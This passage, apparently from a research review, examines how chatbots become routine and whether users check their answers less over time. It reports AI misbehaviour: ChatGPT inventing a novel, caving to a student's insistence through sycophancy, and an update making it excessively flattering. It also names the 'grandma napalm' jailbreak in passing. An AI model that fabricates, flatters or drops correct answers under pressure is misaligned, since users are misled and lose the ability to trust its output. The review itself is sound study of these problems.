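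Neville also studied YouTube videos in which people unpack and demonstrate the Echo. He treats the presenters as "warm experts", Bakardjieva's term for people who help beginners with a new technology, and argues that they misrepresented privacy concerns while encouraging viewers to buy. Newcomers could therefore learn to use the speaker without understanding the privacy concerns. The work is a strongly critical master's thesis, and part of it rests on his own experience of living with an Echo. His analysis of Amazon's terms is firmer evidence because other researchers can consult the same archive.

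Someone in the home, as well as the company, may be listening through a smart speaker. After submitting their paper, Brause and Blank came across a news report about a husband who had used smart speakers and connected devices to spy on his wife at home. Domestication theory often describes a household as having shared values and rules, but in a home like this one, a wife may have good reason to distrust a device that her husband has set up exactly as he wants.

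### What carries over to chatbots

The findings about how people live with a device apply most easily to chatbots. Where people use a chatbot will still affect who else hears its answers, and people will still use it in ways its makers did not plan. They will probably also explain its behaviour by giving it a character. If an owner can see a vacuum cleaner as refined, a user can easily see a chatbot as careful, because it writes in sentences and apologises. A user who sees it as careful may check its answers less.

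The findings about failure are harder to apply to chatbots. The Kents had asked for a game, so they knew when it had not started. Many requests to smart speakers were as easy to check. In one analysis that Brause and Blank cite, music made up 40% of requests and information only 17%. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact usually has no answer in mind to compare with the reply. The same was true of questions to smart speakers, but the old assistants often replied that they could not find an answer, which gave people a reason to look elsewhere. A chatbot is more likely to give an answer, whether or not it is right.

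People may therefore learn a chatbot's limits only where its failures are obvious. A user will notice if it writes a letter in the wrong language, but will learn nothing from a wrong date they never check, and may even remember that answer as a success. Luger and Sellen's interviewees sometimes formed a lasting low opinion of phone assistants after two failures, and a few answers that seem right might produce a high opinion of a chatbot just as quickly. The interviews cannot show whether this happens, because the phone assistants' failures were too obvious.

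Data collection is a closer parallel, since a year without visible trouble is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. But an owner cannot inspect Amazon's computers, whereas a parent can read the leaflet in the medicine box. People who check can find many of a chatbot's factual errors. The speaker owners' experience suggests that people might stop checking partly because doubting something they use every day is tiring. Yet some owners kept the speaker out of the bedroom, a rule they could follow without worrying about microphones for the rest of the day. The grandmother's rule about reading the medicine box could similarly spare her family from having to doubt every recipe.

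## How chatbots become part of a routine

The argument's first premise is that repeated use makes an assistant a familiar part of daily routine. Studies of chatbot users mostly support this, but the routines they describe are often lighter than the word "routine" suggests, and companies as well as users help create them. Unlike a smart speaker, which sits on a counter where its owners pass it every day, a chatbot may be on a person's phone, in a browser tab and inside a word processor all at once. It has no single purpose, it may remember what its user said last month, and the company that runs it can change its behaviour overnight.

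### Domestication without a device

Appropriation used to begin with a purchase, which gave a family a reason to discuss whether it wanted a computer and what for. Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot for free by typing a question, without telling the rest of the household. Some people never choose to start, because a chatbot appears in an app they already have. People also have to decide again whether to use a chatbot for each new kind of question, such as whether to ask about a rash after a year of asking for recipes.

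Objectification, the process of giving a technology a place in the home, is the hardest to apply because a chatbot is not a physical object. *From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of American students who used ChatGPT, treats it as learning how to talk to the chatbot and building up a stock of prompts that work. A closer equivalent to placing an object in the home might be the app's position on the phone's home screen, or one long conversation that a user returns to for meal plans. Other people in the house rarely see either of these, so parents can't monitor a teenager's chatbot use as they could monitor a computer in the living room.

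Incorporation applies to chatbots more easily, because people can use a chatbot at regular times wherever it is. So does conversion, although it now often involves hiding chatbot use. A student might show friends a funny reply but not tell a tutor that the chatbot helped with an essay. The student then can't ask the tutor whether the chatbot's explanation was right.

The range of uses matters more. The parent in the fever example had learned little about doses from a year of asking about dinner and spelling. Routine use weakens the checks that matter only if familiarity with one kind of question carries over to another.

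### A year of messages from 36 students

The most detailed record of chatbot domestication comes from 36 undergraduates at a research university in the northeastern United States. Ammari and colleagues recruited them with campus flyers and collected their full ChatGPT histories, 12 in October 2023 and 24 in January 2024. The histories contained 1,631 chats and 10,536 messages, the earliest from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. The students had written these messages before they volunteered, so they weren't trying to impress a researcher.

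The team returned to the same data a year later in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which explains the coding in most detail. Two researchers read 1,882 messages and sorted them into 42 narrow categories, such as code writing and grammar checks. They grouped these into five broad ones: seeking information, generating content, working on language, interacting with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's own behaviour when an exchange went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled the full set. To test its labels, the researchers judged 100 messages from each broad category themselves. Agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

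Two researchers then reread these samples by hand and identified five of what Bakardjieva calls "use genres". The agreement scores apply to the broad categories, so the genres depend more on the researchers' interpretation. Both papers have five genres but name most of them differently.

| Name in the 2025 paper | Name in the 2026 paper | What students did |
|---|---|---|
| Academic workhorse | Workhorse | Asked for facts, explanations and finished answers, usually in one or two turns |
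| Emotional companion | Anthropomorphic sensemaking | Treated ChatGPT as a social partner, with thanks, jokes and an occasional worry |
| Repair and negotiation | Algorithmic auditing and repair | Corrected errors, reworded requests and pressed for a better answer |
| Metacognitive partner | Metacognitive processing | Tried out their own understanding on ChatGPT |
| Trust calibration | Trust calibration and verification | Questioned whether an answer was reliable, or rejected it |

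The workhorse genre was by far the most common. The phrase "Group of answer choices", which gets copied along with a pasted multiple-choice question, appeared 1,391 times. Students learned that more detailed requests got better answers, and when a broad question failed, they usually narrowed it, for example by pasting in a single error message. Only 10 of the 36 students used ChatGPT to examine their own thinking. One of them gave it a paper on hardware security section by section and then answered questions on it, over 71 turns.

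The change of name from "emotional companion" reflects a real difference between the papers. The 2025 paper describes ChatGPT as a confidant to whom students brought their stress and small victories, and puts gratitude and celebration at 12% of interactions. For the 2026 paper, the team searched the messages for particular words and found "thank you" or "thanks" 31 times and "please" 154 times. Only a handful of messages mentioned a personal difficulty, and nearly all of those had a practical purpose, such as an email asking a professor to accept late work. The 12% may be a share of a smaller set of messages, since the 2025 abstract refers to just over 2,600 prompts. Even so, the word counts are better evidence, and they suggest these students mainly used ChatGPT to get through coursework.

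Students used ChatGPT less during the spring break, the summer and the winter holidays, so it had a place in their yearly schedule, as incorporation requires. But the average student had only 45 chats, less than one a week over a full year, and a typical session lasted 13 minutes. The number of chats varied widely between students, so a few heavy users probably raised the average.

### What the students did when ChatGPT failed

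Some students used their knowledge of the subject to correct ChatGPT. One, who was working out how the liquid level in a buffer tank changes over time, noticed that ChatGPT's equation left out the liquid's density and proposed a better equation, which ChatGPT adopted. Others wrote "that's wrong" and asked again, or overruled ChatGPT's choice of programming method. Some became more polite after an error, as if to get a better answer.

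Ammari and colleagues call this skill repair literacy, the ability to diagnose a chatbot's failures, work around them and recover from them. They argue that students learn it through use, with hardly any teaching. This is some evidence against the argument's fourth premise, that experience doesn't restore checks. But as with smart speakers, people could only repair failures they had recognised. Code that won't run makes the error obvious, and the engineering student knew enough physics to notice that the density was missing.

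Students' attempts to repair an answer can also make it worse. One student told ChatGPT, "i said its A, so say that". Because chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a mistaken student can get one to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and come away more confident. Students can't tell from an apology who was right, and ChatGPT wrote "I apologize" 415 times in these chat histories.

In many of the failures, the user did not argue with ChatGPT. When a student asked for recent young-adult fiction, ChatGPT recommended *Floodlight*, a novel it had made up, including the plot and a publication date of January 2022. The student asked where to find it, and ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as a quiet loss of trust, but the student may equally have believed ChatGPT and gone to look for the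 book.

Only 7 of the 36 students openly questioned ChatGPT's reliability, which the researchers call trust calibration, and the words "are you sure" appeared six times. These counts don't measure how often students checked answers, because comparing an answer with lecture notes would leave no trace in the chat. The chat histories are better evidence of what students wanted to know about ChatGPT itself. Students rarely asked about it, even after a year in which it had become an ordinary study aid, and none asked which version they were using, whether it could browse the web, or whether it stored what they typed.

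### Play, errands and company

Many early users treated generative AI as a toy. In *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, Heuser and Vulpius (2026) observed two Reddit forums, one for ChatGPT and one for the image generator Midjourney, during the technology's public breakthrough. They describe three kinds of play: roleplaying, posing "what if" questions, and jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to break its own rules. The title refers to a well-known jailbreak in which users asked ChatGPT to play a grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about making napalm.

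Luger and Sellen's interviewees had also started by joking with Siri, but mostly on their own. On Reddit, people posted their results, and others copied and improved on them. Heuser and Vulpius call this collaborative domestication. In the original theory, a household makes a technology its own before showing it to outsiders, a stage called conversion. On these forums, people showed the technology to outsiders as part of learning what it was. Thousands of strangers on a forum may also spot a mistake that would go unnoticed in a private chat. But learning to get around a chatbot's refusals teaches people little about whether its tax advice is sound.

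Forum enthusiasts are unusual users. *Beyond the hype* (Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann, 2026) identifies four types of early ChatGPT adopters, who had conflicting motives and weighed the risks differently. Play is therefore one way into routine use, but many students seem to have started with homework instead.

Replika is an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. For *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale interviewed 20 women who used it every day and found that it had become part of their errands. Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life*, which summarises the study, gives the example of Julie, who messages her chatbot from a supermarket when she is unsure what to cook. It suggests swapping an ingredient, chats to her while she shops and later talks her through the recipe at home. Other women used Replika to make chores more bearable, to cope with illness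 or isolation, or to give their day some structure.

These women knew that Replika was a machine, but some still wondered whether it might one day become something more. Depounti and Natale argue that this sense of wonder persisted as part of ordinary use and helped the women domesticate the chatbot. Daily use made Replika easy to live with, but many of the women still had a limited understanding of how it worked, and some believed in hidden control or censorship. The study covers keen daily users of one app, so it can't show how many people make a chatbot this much a part of their routine.

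### People who don't make it a routine

In *Framework Domestication of AI Tools in the Everyday Lives of Croatian Citizens*, Mravunac, Žagi and Petrović (2026) surveyed 500 members of an online panel, including people whom studies of enthusiasts leave out. About 27% used AI tools at least weekly, 28% a few times a month, 22% a few times a year and 24% never. The paper reports that 45.5% of Croatians are non-users, but this figure includes people who rarely use AI as well as those who never do.

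Among people who had never used AI tools, 57% said they didn't know enough about them, 33% weren't interested and 27% distrusted them. Mravunac and colleagues conclude that domestication often fails at the appropriation stage. The answers about knowledge fit that conclusion, but a lack of interest isn't necessarily a failure, and domestication theory has always counted refusal as a reasonable outcome.

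Of the 272 people who used AI at least a few times a month, about 61% agreed that it was already part of their everyday life, compared with about 11% of rare users and non-users. This gap fits the first premise, but the survey questioned each person only once, so using AI may have made it feel ordinary, or people who already felt at ease with it may have used it more. Nearly four in ten regular users did not agree, which suggests that someone can use a chatbot several times a month without thinking of it as part of daily life.

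### What changed on home computers

ChatGPT appears to have been little used in American homes at the end of 2024. In the browsing panel that Blank and colleagues studied, 16.3% of households had ever opened it on a home computer by then, and it took up 0.40% of all browsing time.

Blank and colleagues also estimated the effects of adopting ChatGPT. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading, because someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT and job sites in the same month. The researchers instead used browsing data from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Among households of similar age and income in the same area, those that spent more time in 2021 on websites whose work a chatbot can do, such as study aids, were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers based their estimates on this difference in 2021 browsing, which later events in a household could not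 have caused.

Blank and colleagues found that adopting ChatGPT increased households' leisure browsing and left their time on productive sites about the same. Search sites' share of browsing fell by about 18 percentage points and news sites' share by 4, while games' share rose by 10. They infer that households finished productive tasks faster with ChatGPT and spent the time saved on leisure.

The direction of these changes is easier to believe than their size. The estimates imply that leisure browsing more than quadrupled, which is a large effect to attribute to a site that takes up so little browsing time. Another possible explanation is that households that did a lot of online schoolwork during the pandemic would have turned to games by 2024 anyway. The two groups' browsing did not diverge in the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

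The fall in search and news use matters because a household might come across a second source there. Adopters still used search, however. Google was the site most over-represented in the half-hour windows around their ChatGPT use, compared with the browsing of similar people who never used ChatGPT. Adopters may have made some of those searches to check an answer, and others just as part of the same homework.

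### Getting used to a new chatbot

Unlike these studies, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people's view of a chatbot changed from week to week. Its participants already used Replika or a similar app, Character.AI. They first rated their own companions on 22 measures, including how intelligent the companion seemed and how attached they felt to it. Then 110 of them began weekly conversations with a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and instructed to act as a companion and keep its replies short. They rated it after each session, and 84 were still taking part in the fourth week.

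In the first week, people rated the new chatbot about the same as their own companions on most measures. The gap widened in the second week and began to close in the third. Hwang and colleagues count 16 of the 22 measures as converging and conclude that people can develop this kind of relationship with a generic chatbot in as few as four conversations.

The gap in perceived intelligence ratings between the new chatbot and people's own companions was almost zero in the first week, 0.81 points in the second and 0.24 in the fourth, so it ended wider than it began. This looks more like disappointment followed by a partial recovery than a steady change. People who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out, which would make the recovery look stronger than it was.

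People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new chatbot from the first conversation. If expectations carry over like this, people who switch apps may not become as cautious again as they were in their first week with a chatbot. That would help familiarity spread in the way the argument requires. But the study only compared one companion with another. It did not test whether people who trust a chatbot's recipes come to trust what it says about medicine.

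### Memory and updates

From the second week onwards, the chatbot in that experiment received the text of a participant's earlier sessions. Its ratings fell that same week, so being remembered was not enough to make people feel closer to it. But every participant had the version with memory, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of memory.

Memory is now a normal feature of chatbots. OpenAI introduced it to ChatGPT in 2024 and extended it in 2025 so that the chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations. The software stores notes about the user or retrieves passages from old chats, and adds them to the text the model continues from. Storing part of what the household knows about itself on a company's computers is a new form of what Brause and Blank called externalization.

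For the user, the main effect is convenience, since a parent who has typed in a child's weight once may not need to type it again. But retyping it was also a chance to check that it was still right. If the chatbot uses last year's weight, or another child's, the parent may see only the dose and not the weight used to calculate it. Memory could also help prevent mistakes. For example, a chatbot that had stored a note about the stronger syrup in the cupboard could prompt the parent to check which bottle they were holding. None of the studies described here measured whether memory more often hides mistakes or helps prevent them.

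Updates, however, can make a familiar chatbot strange again. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. That August it replaced GPT-4o, the model many people were used to, then restored it for paying users after complaints. The original theory hardly covered cases in which people lose a technology they still own.

An update can also make users' knowledge of a chatbot out of date without any sign that the chatbot has changed. The students often saw messages about ChatGPT's limits, and they often left the conversation after one. Their histories contained the phrase "as an AI" 132 times and "September 2021", the model's knowledge cutoff, 63 times. A student who learned in 2023 not to ask ChatGPT about recent events would now be following a poor rule, since chatbots can search the web. New users see fewer of these reminders that an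 answer might be wrong.

### Whether the assistant also domesticates the user

Ignacio Siles and colleagues argued in *The Mutual Domestication of Users and Algorithmic Recommendations on Netflix* (2019) that users and platforms domesticate each other. They interviewed 25 Netflix users in Costa Rica, who fitted recommendations into their viewing rituals and sometimes resisted them. Meanwhile, Netflix used what they watched to decide what to offer next, trying to turn them into better customers.

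The objection is stronger for chatbots, because a chatbot responds to everything its user types. A student learns to write requests that get good answers. The chatbot stores details about the student and uses them to tailor its replies, so the student brings it more questions. Meanwhile, the company can see which replies keep people coming back and adjust the model accordingly. After a year the student has a comfortable routine, but much of that comfort may come from the company's design.

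Ammari and colleagues found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would keep using it, while statements of its limits predicted less use. The apologies may not have caused the continued use, since students who bother to correct a chatbot may already be committed to it. But a company that wanted more return visits could easily conclude that its chatbot should apologise freely and say little about what it can't do. Users would then have one less reason to check its answers. Ammari and colleagues also warn that a warm manner can make students less wary, but this is still a hypothesis because they did not compare warmer and cooler versions of ChatGPT.

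Users can resist being shaped by chatbots. About a quarter of the Croatian panel never used AI. A student told ChatGPT never to use a particular programming function again. Reddit users turned a product that its makers present as a helpful assistant into a disreputable grandmother. Even daily users can remain wary, like the medical student in Beacock and colleagues' ethnography who relied on a chatbot he had never trusted.

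These examples are good evidence that people control what they ask a chatbot for and when they stop, but weaker evidence that they control what it remembers or how a company has tuned it. A user can usually delete a stored memory, but only after finding out that it exists, and none of the 36 students asked what ChatGPT kept. A parent can decide never to ask a chatbot about medicine, but if it remembers that the child had a fever last week, it may still offer medical advice during a conversation about soup.

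## Scrutiny: how often users check, and whether they check less with time

The argument's second premise is that people check an assistant less as it becomes familiar. Most users say they check at least some of what a chatbot tells them, and a few say they used to check more. Testing this premise requires following the same people over time, but most studies have looked at each user only once.

### Checking an answer and reshaping it

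People respond to a chatbot's answer in several ways that can look like oversight. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) separates evaluative oversight, which is checking an answer without changing it, from interventionist oversight, which is changing what the chatbot produces or does. A parent is evaluating when they compare a dose the chatbot gave with the leaflet, and intervening when they ask for a shorter answer, tell the chatbot it has made a mistake, or insist on approving an order before it goes through.

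Users can ask for many changes to an answer without ever checking whether it is correct. If a parent asks an assistant to convert a medicine dose to teaspoons and then to put it in a timetable, a wrong dose can go unnoticed through both changes. Revision sometimes exposes an error by chance, as when the new version contains a different number. But a count of how often people revise their requests mainly measures the effort they put into getting what they want, and they may put much less into checking whether it is right.

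Each way of studying users also misses part of what they do. Surveys record what people remember, or would like to believe, about themselves. Chat logs contain everything users typed to the chatbot, including "are you sure?", but don't show whether they checked its answer against a medicine leaflet. Browser records can show a visit to a health website but not a phone call to a pharmacist.

### What people say about checking

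*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,503 Americans. The researchers came from Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service advertising. They asked people to describe in their own words whether they checked AI output, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

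Only a quarter mentioned comparing the output with another source, the kind of scrutiny that counts as verification. Some of the others may have done so but left it out of a short answer. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only when an answer looks wrong will miss plausible errors.

Some people who didn't check said they used AI only for entertainment or other things that didn't matter. Some thought checking defeated the purpose of a tool they used to save time, and one blamed laziness. Others had stopped checking as they grew used to AI, as the second premise predicts. One wrote, "At first I would check the results of AI," and explained that long use had made them more trusting. But other people had become warier after an AI gave them references that didn't exist, and the survey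 did not count how many had changed in each direction. Both groups were also relying on memory, and people who now trust a chatbot may remember being more careful at first than they were.

Many people check selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 38% of participants said they always verified a chatbot's answers and 51% said it depended on the situation. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew too little to judge it themselves, and when it seemed illogical. Someone who checks this way will check less often if their questions become more trivial, so a fall in the total number of checks would be poor evidence that users become less careful with time.

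### Can people trust a chatbot and still check it?

Familiarity might reduce checking by increasing trust. Pyae tested part of this explanation with an online survey of 153 people recruited from technology-oriented communities, about 67% of whom used chatbots daily. Of all respondents, 67.3% agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", while 10.5% disagreed. Only 36.6% agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, and nearly half chose the midpoint of the scale.

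Pyae found almost no relationship between reported trust and reported checking. The correlation was .01, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean that people with more trust always reported less checking. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from −.15 to .17. In written answers, some people said they both trusted the chatbot and checked it. One usually trusted it if they had given it all the necessary data, but wrote "i always check the response".

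The result depends partly on five people who gave the same score to every statement, which suggests they weren't reading carefully. Choosing the top score throughout means reporting both high trust and frequent checking, and choosing the bottom score means reporting little of either, so such answers push the correlation upwards. When Pyae removed these five people, the correlation became −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. That is still compatible with no relationship, but also with a modest tendency for people who trust more to check less.

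Another problem is that each attitude or behaviour was measured with a single question. People's answers vary slightly from day to day, and this noise pulls correlations towards zero. If two-fifths of the variation in each answer were noise, for example, a true correlation of −.20 would appear as about −.12. The statement about double-checking also doesn't define the term, so one person may have thought of using a search engine and another of rereading.

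Nearly 70% of the sample were students, and most studied computing or engineering. They may check more than other people because their courses teach them to test results, or they may overstate how much they check because they know they should. We can't tell from their answers how often, say, a retired couple checks a chatbot's advice about a boiler. Pyae also didn't ask whether anyone's checking had changed. Even if trust and checking are unrelated, people could check less over time as asking the chatbot becomes a habit.

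In Pyae's survey, about three-quarters of respondents said they often asked a chatbot to rephrase or improve an answer, and those who did tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of .48. The correlation between double-checking and satisfaction was only .21, and it almost disappeared when Pyae used a rank-based method. This may be because asking for a better letter usually produces one, while checking a correct answer leaves the user with the same answer. If so, everyday experience rewards asking for revisions more than checking, and people could become more active users without becoming more careful.

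Users also said they checked some kinds of output more than others. When Pyae asked what they always verified, 68.0% chose facts, 51.6% numbers, 47.7% work-related output and 36.6% creative ideas. Most of these choices are sensible, but nearly half the sample did not choose numbers, which matter most in an answer about dosing.

### What chat logs show

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for signs of skilled use in 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. A language model recorded whether each of 11 behaviours appeared, such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

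In about one in eight conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but scrutinized the work less. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the work over several turns. They were also 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

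Anthropic offers three explanations. People may see a polished document and assume it is finished. They may be asking for things that need less factual precision, such as a web page layout. Or they may be checking somewhere else, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The last explanation is particularly plausible for code, because running it is usually a better test than asking Claude whether it works. It is less plausible for a letter to a landlord, which the user can only test by sending it. The published comparison combines code and documents, so it can't show whether people who asked for letters checked them less.

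Across all the conversations, those in which people refined the work were 5.6 times as likely as the rest to include a question about Claude's reasoning. Refining the work might encourage checking, but a long conversation also gives a user more chances to do both, and a difficult task may call for both. The index covers a single week, so it can't show whether anyone's behaviour changed. Anthropic plans to compare new and experienced users in later work.

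### What people do outside the chat

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded checks that a chat log would not show. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer on the screen and a button that opened a web search. The chatbot was wrong on half the questions. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited, with their consent.

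In this setting, checking depended much more on the person than on the chatbot's answer. Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, 63 never did, and only about a quarter did for some questions. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong, but they did so more when they thought a question would be hard for it.

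In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites, which conflicts with Pyae's result. Yazan and colleagues measured both trust and checking better, because they recorded behaviour and used four questions about trust instead of one. But they asked about trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot in an error. Frequent chatbot users also reported higher trust. That fits the idea that use builds trust and trust reduces checking, but people who trusted chatbots from the start may have used them more.

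The experiment also offers a small test of whether the same people check less over time. Their likelihood of visiting other websites did not fall detectably between the first question and the last. They sent fewer messages to the chatbot as the task went on, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. But the session took about 20 minutes on average, and people knew that the extension was recording them, so these results provide little evidence about a year of use at home.

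People rarely use the links that chatbots provide. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over ChatGPT's references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, and these were the highest rates of any system tested. Most were still satisfied with the answers. These figures fit the surveys, because someone who opens a source for one answer in eight can truthfully say that they check sometimes, and others may prefer to run their own search.

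### New and long-standing users

If people check less with time, we might expect long-standing users to check less than new ones. Studies comparing light and heavy users have had conflicting results. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), people who used AI more often reported thinking more critically about its output. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with a sample representative of the US population, found that frequent users relied more on AI advice and that few people verified its responses. Both could be true, since frequent users may check more answers than others and still act on more unchecked ones. However, how often people use AI is only a rough guide to how long they have used it, because someone can become a daily user within a week.

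Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compared long-standing users, who had joined Claude at least six months before the February sample, with newer users. A language model sorted their conversations into five types. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures.

| Type of conversation | What the user does | Under six months | Six months or more |
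|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little further discussion | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | Reports results back to Claude, such as error messages | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | Refines the work together with Claude | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Learning | Asks for knowledge or an explanation | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check or improve the user's own work | 4.4% | 5.6% |

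Long-standing users handed over fewer tasks and refined more of the work with Claude, which suggests that they don't simply accept whatever it returns. The label "validation" is misleading because it covers people who ask Claude to look over something they have written. Its increase from 4.4% to 5.6% therefore means that Claude checked users' work in a larger share of conversations. None of the five types measures how often users check Claude's work. The figures mainly concern how users reshape the work, and they are compatible with more checking outside the chat, less of it or no change.

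They also don't show that anyone changed. Suppose 100 people sign up in August. Half like to work through a task with the chatbot, and half hand it over and accept the first result. By February, 40 of the first half and 20 of the second are still using it. Two-thirds of the remaining users now work through their tasks, up from half, although nobody has changed their habits. This survivorship bias could also lower the share, if the people who worry most about errors give up and the more trusting users stay.

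People who signed up at different times may also have differed from the start, which researchers call a cohort effect. Many early Claude users were programmers. Anthropic notes that a rise in sign-ups around February 2026 brought in more casual users, and that newer users were more likely to ask for sports scores or party food. People have little reason to discuss a sports score over several turns.

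Anthropic tried to allow for such differences when it compared how often conversations succeeded. Long-standing users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher, and about 3 points higher among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, so easier tasks are less likely to explain the whole gap. Survivorship bias remains, because people who get good results from Claude are more likely to keep using it, whatever the task. The success ratings also came from Claude, which could easily count a conversation as successful when the user had accepted a plausible error without complaint.

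### Studies that follow the same people

Following individuals over time avoids these problems, but public chat logs seldom allow it. WildChat, one of the largest collections, has more than 2.6 million users, but nearly 95% of them appear in only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users of WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot who had longer histories. Their behaviour changed little, and often in different directions on the two services. For instance, Copilot users made a narrower range of requests over time, while less active WildChat users made a wider range. These findings are about what people asked for and do not show whether they checked the answers.

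Two other long-running studies measured how people felt about chatbots, but neither reported how often people checked the answers. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people saw a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, and told it more about themselves. Seeing it as more competent could lead people to check it less. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants a year after a five-week experiment to find out what predicted problematic use. During the experiment, they had not reported becoming more dependent on AI.

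*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, and people came to rate AI as somewhat more reliable. But the number of participants went from 21 to 36 and then to 23 as some people left and others joined, so differences between the surveys partly reflect who answered. The surveys measured whether people thought they could prove an answer correct, not whether they had tried. The paper describes the work as a pilot and includes no statistical tests.

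*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the same 96 students on an American data analysis course after each of six assignments between September and December. Three assignments were individual homework and three were stages of a team project. For homework, 59.5% of the students who had used a chatbot checked its output by running tests, compared with 20.5% for team projects. The share who did no checking was 3.7% for homework and 8.1% for team projects.

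Some of the difference arose because the first team assignment involved no coding and left little to test. But the gap persisted in later team assignments that did involve coding. The researchers suggest that each student may have assumed someone else would catch the errors. The family at the dinner table had found it easier to deal with the Echo's mistakes because four people could hear them. A team loses that advantage when its members check separately, or don't check because they expect others to. The main lesson for the second premise is that the same person's checking can change a great deal within weeks for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The team and homework assignments alternated through the term, so checking did not decline steadily with experience.

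*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long experiment at the MIT Media Lab that tested whether talking to a chatbot taught people to spot false news on their own. The 67 participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average while they had the chatbot's help.

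By the fourth week, however, people's accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15.3% lower than at the start. If using the chatbot caused that decline, people could check as often as before and still catch fewer errors. But the study had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, so the decline may have had another cause, such as people tiring of the task.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) comes closest to showing a decline in checking within the same people. Participants answered questions about videos over three rounds, by watching the relevant part or asking an AI assistant. The share who went straight to the assistant rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. But when the assistant began giving deceptive answers, the share who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from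 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones.

Some people therefore became more careful within a few rounds, but most of the change was towards relying more on the assistant. A few rounds of an experiment are also very different from a year in which a chatbot becomes part of family life.

None of these studies shows whether the same people check a chatbot less over months of ordinary use. For now, the second premise rests on some users' recollections of their own behavior, the link between trust and checking in a single session, and short experiments.

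### A study that could settle the question

A better test would recruit people who are new to a chatbot and randomly assign half to start using it now and half to start in a year. After that year, both groups would answer the same questions using the same version of the chatbot. Any difference in checking could then come from the year of use, since random assignment would make the groups alike at the start and neither would have a better chatbot. The researchers would also test the first group in its first weeks of use, to see whether its members had changed by the end of the year.

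The researchers would plant errors in some answers, such as a wrong closing time for a museum, that a user could find by checking an ordinary source. They would spread these errors through the year and match them for difficulty and importance. They would mix them with correct answers, because a person who has learned where the chatbot is reliable should check less there and just as much elsewhere. If long-term users checked less everywhere and missed more of the errors, that would support the premise. If they checked less only where the chatbot was nearly always right, they would have become more efficient without becoming careless.

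The researchers could record checks outside the chat by combining a browser extension with short diaries and occasional home visits. If 60% of new users and 50% of long-standing users checked a given kind of answer, the study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for dropouts.

Keeping half the participants away from chatbots for a year would be hard now that so many people use them. A more practical version could recruit existing users and randomly assign some to start using a chatbot for one new purpose, such as home repairs. Revealing each planted error straight away would teach people to check, so the researchers would have to wait until the end and plant only errors that do no harm in the meantime. To test a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose of paracetamol, they could ask participants to advise an imaginary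 parent, but people may check less carefully for an imaginary child than for their own.

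## Reliance: when using an answer unchecked is reasonable and when it is a mistake

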